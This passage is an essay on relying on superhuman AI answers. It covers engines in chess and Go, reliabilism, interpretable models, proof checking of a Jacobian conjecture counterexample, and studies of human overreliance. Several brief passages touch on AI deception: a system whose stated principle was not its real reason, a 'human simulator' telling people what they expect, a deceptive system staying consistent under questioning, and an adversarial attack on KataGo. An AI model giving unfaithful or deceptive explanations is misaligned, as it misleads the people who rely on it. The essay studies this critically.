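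Those computers suggested only one move, and for most of the period the best players could beat them. Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that the computers helped mainly by replacing scarce human training partners. People can therefore get stronger by practising against a computer whose play contains nothing new about chess, so better results alone don't show that players have learned new ideas from an engine.

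Analysing games with an engine doesn't guarantee improvement either. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) includes a test of 3,000 Lichess players who had played at least one game against a bot. The number of those games they analysed had no detectable effect on their accuracy against people (estimate 0.02, standard error 0.02). Analysing lost games had a small positive effect in one version of the statistics (0.15, standard error 0.07) but no clear effect in another (0.09, standard error 0.06). Players chose which games to analyse, so the small effect may reflect the habits of people who study their losses.

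Engines have made opening preparation much faster at the top level. In Chess.com's *Vishy Anand Interview*, five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand said that a computer now takes two seconds to find some of the ideas that a team of four needed one or two weeks to find in 1995. He told Lichess in 2026 that a player can learn a new opening in hours, where the grandmaster Efim Geller once needed six months. Anand estimated that following the engine's suggestions gets a player "60% of the way", but the player will still lack many of the finer points.

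Players normally prepare the first 10 to 25 moves, according to The India Forum, which also describes a game Arjun Erigaisi won with 40 moves of preparation. He played almost the whole game from memory. The result alone would not distinguish him from someone who had memorised the same moves without understanding them. To find out what players have learned, researchers would have to exclude prepared moves or use Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. They could compare the quality of Chess960 games from before and after engines became superhuman, though strong players played few such games in the early years.

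Players also learned from the AlphaZero games that DeepMind published. In *Game Changer* (2019), Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan described recurring ideas in these games, such as advancing a pawn on the edge of the board until it restricts the enemy king. World champion Magnus Carlsen said that year that AlphaZero had influenced his play. A teacher can pass on these ideas because they come with reasons, and a player can see when a reason doesn't hold. But the reasons came from Sadler and Regan, not from AlphaZero, and there seems to be no controlled test of whether their readers play better in new positions.

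### Anand on arguing with engines

In the 2026 interview with Lichess, Anand also said that people can still disagree with an engine, but "we have lost the ability to explain why" (quoted from the recording by Cui and colleagues). A player may feel that an engine's move is wrong for a human game, or that another move is just as good, but have no argument against the engine's score.

Even before engines, players couldn't always explain their moves. Anand said on Conversations with Tyler that as a young, intuitive player, "I would find the correct move very often", but he didn't really know why. The remark to Lichess is therefore weak evidence that chess players understand less than they used to. It may mean that standards have risen, since an explanation that would once have persuaded other grandmasters now has to hold up when checked with a much stronger engine.

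Engines seem to have weakened a practice in which players gave each other reasons. In a 2021 interview quoted by Choi and colleagues, Shin Jinseo said that professionals used to replay their games together and discuss which moves were mistakes. He said this became "almost meaningless" after engines arrived, because an engine immediately shows how much a move lowers the chance of winning. That drop identifies mistakes more reliably than a discussion would, but players can't learn from it what to do differently in another game.

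Anand still thinks that understanding matters. In February 2026, the former champion said that players now receive so many conclusions from computers that only a deep understanding of them separates one player from another, according to NDTV's *Deep Understanding Of Data True Differentiator In Modern Chess* (2026). His view is plausible, given that he has prepared for world championships both with and without strong engines, but the large studies can't test it because they record players' moves, not their reasons.

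Researchers could test whether professional Go players understand what they learn from engines by asking them to teach it. A professional would study a new corner sequence with an engine and then explain it to weaker players, without showing them the engine's estimates or variations. Another group would see the same moves without the explanation. Both groups would then play positions in which a nearby stone is in a different place and the usual reply no longer works. If the professional understood the sequence and could put the reason for it into words, the players who heard the explanation should notice the difference more often than those who saw only the moves.

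## Whether reliability can replace understanding

A professional who wants to teach a new corner sequence in Go needs to know why it works, but someone who only needs the right answer might not, if they have another good reason to rely on it. Some philosophers think a record of success is a good enough reason. Another argument is that explanations add nothing when a system knows far more than its listeners.

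### Trusting a record

The argument for doing without explanations has two premises:

1. People are justified in relying on an answer if it came from a reliable method or passed an independent check.
2. A good record can show that a method is reliable, and a check can confirm an answer, even if nobody knows why the answer is right.
3. Therefore people can be justified in relying on an answer that nobody can explain.

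Philosophers developed this argument for computer simulations, which perform too many calculations for anyone to follow. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know every step that matters for accepting its result. The process is essentially opaque if no human could know all those steps. Humphreys had concluded in 2004 that computational science must stop insisting on transparency, because the speed that makes computers useful also makes their calculations impossible to follow.

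Neural networks are also harder to interpret than conventional simulations. A person with unlimited time could work through a weather simulation and recognise each step as part of a calculation about wind or heat, but the individual steps in Leela's network have no such meaning.

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that scientists can trust simulations even when they are opaque. It builds on reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup makes another good cup likely only if the machine is reliable, because a bad machine makes a good cup by luck.

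In Goldman's theory, people don't have to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek think scientists should have reasons to believe it is. They name four sources of such reasons. Scientists can test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements. They can also compare models with different structures, look at the method's past successes and failures, and consult experts. Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak evidence by itself. Comparing models helps less if they are likely to make the same mistake, as several Go engines did with rings.

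The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case for medicine in 2019. Buijsman (2026) summarises and disputes it in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. London points out that doctors often don't know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this theory was false.

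London concludes that regulators should approve a system for the specific tasks on which it has passed tests, and that a general preference for simpler but less accurate systems is a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, which gives designers a reason to build them. This is a fair practical point, since an accurate system helps nobody if clinicians ignore it, but it doesn't show that their preference is wise.

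Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability as a means to another end, which they can often reach more directly. For example, a system's reliability justifies relying on it, and comparing its results for different groups can reveal discrimination. This argument is persuasive for a bank or a hospital, but it doesn't help a chess student who wants to understand a move, because the engine's record of wins can't explain it.

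### What a record leaves out

A record without mistakes limits how often a system is likely to fail. If it has answered n cases correctly, the highest error rate p that would still give such a run a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 correct answers in a row, the error rate is probably below 0.3%. But that estimate holds only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The Go program KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was very weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent who built rings on purpose.

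A low error rate may also be too high if the errors are serious enough. Humphreys later raised this objection to reliabilism, and Durán tries to answer it in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025). Suppose a program that identifies suspects from photographs has an excellent record and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. The mistake barely changes the program's accuracy, yet Humphreys thinks one such error can be enough reason to stop treating it as a source of knowledge.

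Durán's clearest example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software reused a module that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the module to store as a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers who had asked why the module worked on Ariane 4 would have found that it depended on lower velocities, and would have known that its record didn't apply at higher ones.

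Durán replies that serious errors occur when one of the grounds for trust is missing, wrong or inadequate. In Ariane's case, a formal check of the module would have found the fault. The reply works well there because engineers could have listed the module's assumptions. It works less well for KataGo, because nobody knew that its judgement depended on the shape of a group until researchers trained a program to beat it. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine can undermine efforts to ensure that a model works beyond the cases used to develop it.

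High accuracy can mislead even on familiar cases. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) discusses a 2016 network that sorted more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with about 95% accuracy. When its developers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, retrained it with random labels as a control, its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but that difference might have been something unrelated to crime, such as facial expression.

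Durán nevertheless calls the network unreliable, because reliability in this theory includes sound scientific practice and expert knowledge as well as accuracy. This seems right, but it weakens the claim that reliability can replace understanding. People reject the network because they know enough about crime and faces to see that faces are no guide to criminality. Nobody knows enough about Go to reject a strange feature in a superhuman Go network in the same way.

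### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin's 2018 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that developers should build models that people can read from the start, rather than trust an opaque model or have a second program explain it. One of its examples is a short set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that they are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in American courts.

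When a model consists entirely of rules, those rules faithfully explain each prediction. A separate, simpler explanation of an opaque model will be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would have to be just as complicated. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians predict what a system will do and make better decisions with it.

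Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between them. So Rudin's advice is good for decisions based on a short list of facts about a person. It has worked less well in chess, where Stockfish's developers replaced its readable evaluation with a neural network because the network made the program stronger. Deep Blue's evaluation was readable, but its moves still weren't easy to explain.

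### When nobody can check the answer

If a record can't settle whether to trust an unusual answer, an explanation might seem to be the natural alternative. A second argument says that it won't help:

1. An explanation gives people a reason to trust an answer only if they have some ability to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.
2. If nobody can check a superhuman system's answer, nobody can check its explanation either.
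3. Therefore, when nobody can check the answer, the explanation gives no reason to trust it.

The first premise is correct, and a little probability shows why. Suppose 80% of a system's answers are right, and a listener looks for faults in each explanation. Let s be the chance that the listener finds no fault when the answer is right, and t the chance when it is wrong. After finding no fault, the listener should believe the answer with probability

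0.8s / (0.8s + 0.2t).

If s is 95% and t is 60%, the explanation raises the probability from 80% to 86%. If explanations for wrong answers are just as hard to fault, s equals t and the probability stays at 80%, however convincing the explanation sounds. The human simulator in the vault story poses this danger because it tells people what they expect to hear.

The second premise is false as a general rule. Most people can't tell at a glance whether 8,051 is prime. If a program outputs "not prime, because 83 × 97 = 8,051", anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication. The explanation is easier to check than the answer alone because it supplies the factors, which are hard to find. The same is true of a forced checkmate in three moves when the explanation covers every legal defence.

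A listener usually can't check an explanation of a quiet chess move this completely. They may confirm that a bishop attacks a pawn and a rook can reach an open file, but be unable to tell whether these facts make the move better than the alternatives. The second argument is therefore strongest for judgements that depend on weighing many things at once, and weakest for answers that break down into small steps.

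In an essay for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers argue that users can get more from AI systems' explanations by questioning the systems as people question one another. People can't inspect one another's brains either, they argue, and often invent reasons for their own choices, so they ask follow-up questions, look for contradictions and ask what someone would say if the facts were different. Chater and Myers want users to do the same with AI systems throughout their use, as well as in safety tests before release.

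Questioning gives a system more chances to say something false that a listener can detect, which lowers t in the formula. But Chater and Myers acknowledge that a deceptive system could stay consistent throughout. An honest system could also stay consistent if it was wrong, as KataGo was about rings.

Changing the case and seeing what the system does tests an explanation better than asking the system about it. Swapping the men and women in the driving dilemma showed that GPT-5.2's stated principle wasn't its real reason. Asking the model about the principle might only have produced another plausible sentence.

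### A counterexample that anyone can check

Mathematics provides the best case for the first argument, because a proof checker can confirm a result that nobody understands. The checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. A small central part of the program usually enforces these rules, so experts can examine that part closely. They don't have to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim they meant to prove.

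The Jacobian conjecture shows how different checking can be from understanding. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If it is never zero, two different inputs that are close enough together give different outputs. The conjecture is that, in this case, no two different inputs anywhere give the same output, and another polynomial map can undo the first.

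In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on X. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he found it using the company's language model Fable 5. The map takes three numbers x, y and z to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, 1 + xy is −1/2, so the output's first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Calculating the determinant takes longer but requires only routine algebra.

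*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Other people published checks in Lean, another proof checker, the same day. People could be certain that the conjecture was false without knowing anything about Fable's record or how it had found the map.

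The calculation did not explain why such a map should exist. Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it first looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant of a map like this could be a polynomial of degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients besides the constant have to be zero (Tao's post has 1,299, apparently a slip). Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find a solution.

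Tao then gives a geometric explanation, which starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Three different inputs give the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because any of its three factors could have been the linear one. But a very slight change to the cubic moves its roots only a little, so anyone who knew that the linear factor had its root near 1 can still pick it out. Inputs close to each other therefore give different outputs, as long as the linear and quadratic factors have no root in common.

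The rest of the construction reduces this to a map from three numbers to three numbers. A linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients together. One equation prevents them from sharing a root and fixes how the overall scale is divided between them, and a second fixes one coefficient of the cubic. That leaves three dimensions on each side. The remaining difficulty is to describe all the allowed pairs using three numbers that can vary freely, with polynomial formulas in both directions. Tao shows by calculation that this works for one choice of the second equation, where a related cubic has exactly two equal roots. He says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this.

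This account made the counterexample much easier to understand but no more certain. It explains why three inputs share an output and what would go wrong if the factors shared a root. Someone who had only checked the determinant would have learned little that they could apply to the two-dimensional case, which was still open when Tao wrote. The explanation is incomplete, as Tao says. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried a different approach that accounts for which products of x, y and z appear in the map, but they couldn't explain the coefficients.

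Tao explains the map and doesn't claim to describe how Fable found it. How Fable found it would matter mainly to someone deciding whether to believe Fable's next result before anyone had checked it.

### What people do with explanations

Outside mathematics, people usually have to judge an answer in limited time and without a proof checker. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from AI systems about as accurate as the people themselves, on tasks such as judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so both s and t in the formula rose. The people who saw explanations did no better overall than those who saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

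Later studies often had similar results. Buijsman reports several experiments in which people saw which features had influenced a system, or what change would have altered its answer. Their decisions improved little or not at all. They were also no better at predicting what the system would do next, which suggests that the explanations hadn't given them much understanding. The experiments are therefore evidence against common kinds of explanation, but they show less about what a good explanation could do.

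The experiments also count against Krishnan's suggestion that people can combine their own judgement with a system's answer if they know which features it considered. They tested something close to this, and it didn't help much.

An accurate AI system doesn't guarantee good decisions by the people using it. In a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, apparently because they left more of the work to the better system.

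People can also make the opposite mistake. Buijsman describes a 2023 experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, in which participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Buijsman gives their accuracy as 55.5% without the system and 53.9% with it, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the other two, because following the advice in a random 28% of disagreements should have raised accuracy by about 8 or 9 percentage points. Either participants changed their minds mostly when they had been right, or the two accuracy figures don't measure what they seem to.

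A system's advertised accuracy has a small effect on how often people agree with it. In a 2019 experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues, people agreed with a system 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. They gave more weight to how well they had seen it perform. That is sensible if later cases resemble the earlier ones, but it can lead people to trust a system on tasks it does poorly.

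Consultants at Boston Consulting Group seem to have made this mistake with GPT-4. It raised their performance by 40% on product ideas but lowered it by 23% on a business problem for which GPT-4 lacked important information. On the business problem, those briefly trained in using GPT-4 did worse than those who weren't.

Explanations have been more useful when they made answers easier to check. In 2023 experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solved mazes with an AI system's help. In hard mazes, highlighting the system's route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, because following a marked path takes much less effort than searching for one. Likewise, it is easier to check the factors of 8,051 than to find them. Buijsman cites a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues in which explanations designed for the task also reduced overreliance.

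Explanations may also keep people alert. In a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola, participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers with or without explanations. People who got no explanations relied on the chatbot more. Its record of good answers had made them less careful, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy fell.

### Deception Chess

Chess is useful for studying advice that may be dishonest, because the adviser can know much more than the player and the board still shows who was right. In 2023, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed having weak players take advice from three stronger ones, two of whom would be lying. A few volunteers tried it, and *Deception Chess* describes the first of the two games they organised.

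The player in that game, Alex, had an estimated rating of 800 to 900 and faced a computer opponent estimated at 1200 to 1300, so Alex's expected score without help was roughly 0.1. Alex played White, with advisers rated up to about 1600, and knew that two of them wanted White to lose. Alex won anyway, but afterwards thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

On move 21, the honest adviser recommended moving the queen to d5. One of the liars agreed that this was the best move, so he steered Alex away from it by inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped there. Alex believed him and played a safer move. Engine analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the liar's explanation was correct and may have saved the game, even though it wasn't his real reason.

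Alex tried to judge the moves rather than who was honest, and found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones. This is evidence against the second argument's claim that people can't assess advice from someone stronger, but it is weak because the liars gave mostly good advice early on to win Alex's trust, and the computer made several bad mistakes before the liars could do much damage.

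In the second game, the player, Max, was new to chess and had trouble with the notation, while the advisers were rated about 1900. Late in the game, a liar suggested taking a rook with a knight. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was short, and Max took the rook. White captured Black's queen on the next move and later won. Afterwards, Max was sure that the adviser who suggested the capture had been lying, and correctly identified the other liar after learning that there were two.

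The honest adviser's warning would have been easy to confirm, since White needed only one move to take the queen. An explanation can be simple to check in principle and still be no help to a listener who lacks the skill or time to check it. The advisers also found it hard to discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they relied on general principles, which a liar can use as easily as an honest person. We can't tell how much any of this matters from two games with different players. A proper experiment would need many games, including some without advice and some in which all the advisers are honest.

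### Which kind of trust suits which task

People can rely on an answer without an explanation when they can check that particular answer, such as a proof, a factorisation or a short forced checkmate. An explanation is then useful mainly for learning from the answer or extending it, as with Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample. People still need to understand why the check works, but they only need to learn this once, not for each answer.

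A track record is a good substitute for a check when cases are numerous and similar, and people soon find out whether the answers were right. Engine reviews of ordinary club games fit this description, as do some kinds of medical screening. In such cases, London's advice to use a system only for tasks on which it has passed tests is sensible. Someone should keep testing the system as conditions change, and should also test the people who use it, because measuring the AI system's accuracy would not have shown the recruiters' results.

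Laboratory experiments can check AlphaFold's predictions, but they are expensive. A biologist can use its confidence scores to choose which predictions to rely on for routine work, and save experiments for important or unusual cases. Explanations can help biologists choose experiments even when they don't prove anything. For example, a claim that a particular charged residue holds a molecule in place suggests which mutation to try first.

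The hardest cases are rare, serious or open to attack, and the system's answers can't be checked quickly. Its track record provides little evidence about such cases, and an explanation it writes may repeat its mistakes. The most useful explanation would be faithful and tested by researchers who changed the system's inputs or activations, because it could show where the system's method stops working. Current methods provide such explanations only for small parts of a network's behaviour.

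Buijsman suggests arranging such decisions so that a person can explain the final choice without referring to the AI system's answer. The system might point out a region of a scan, for instance, and leave the doctor to decide what is there. This gives patients reasons they can question and keeps the doctor paying attention. But it limits how far the system can improve on human judgement. For example, a Go professional who followed the same rule in 2016 might well have refused to play AlphaGo's move 37.
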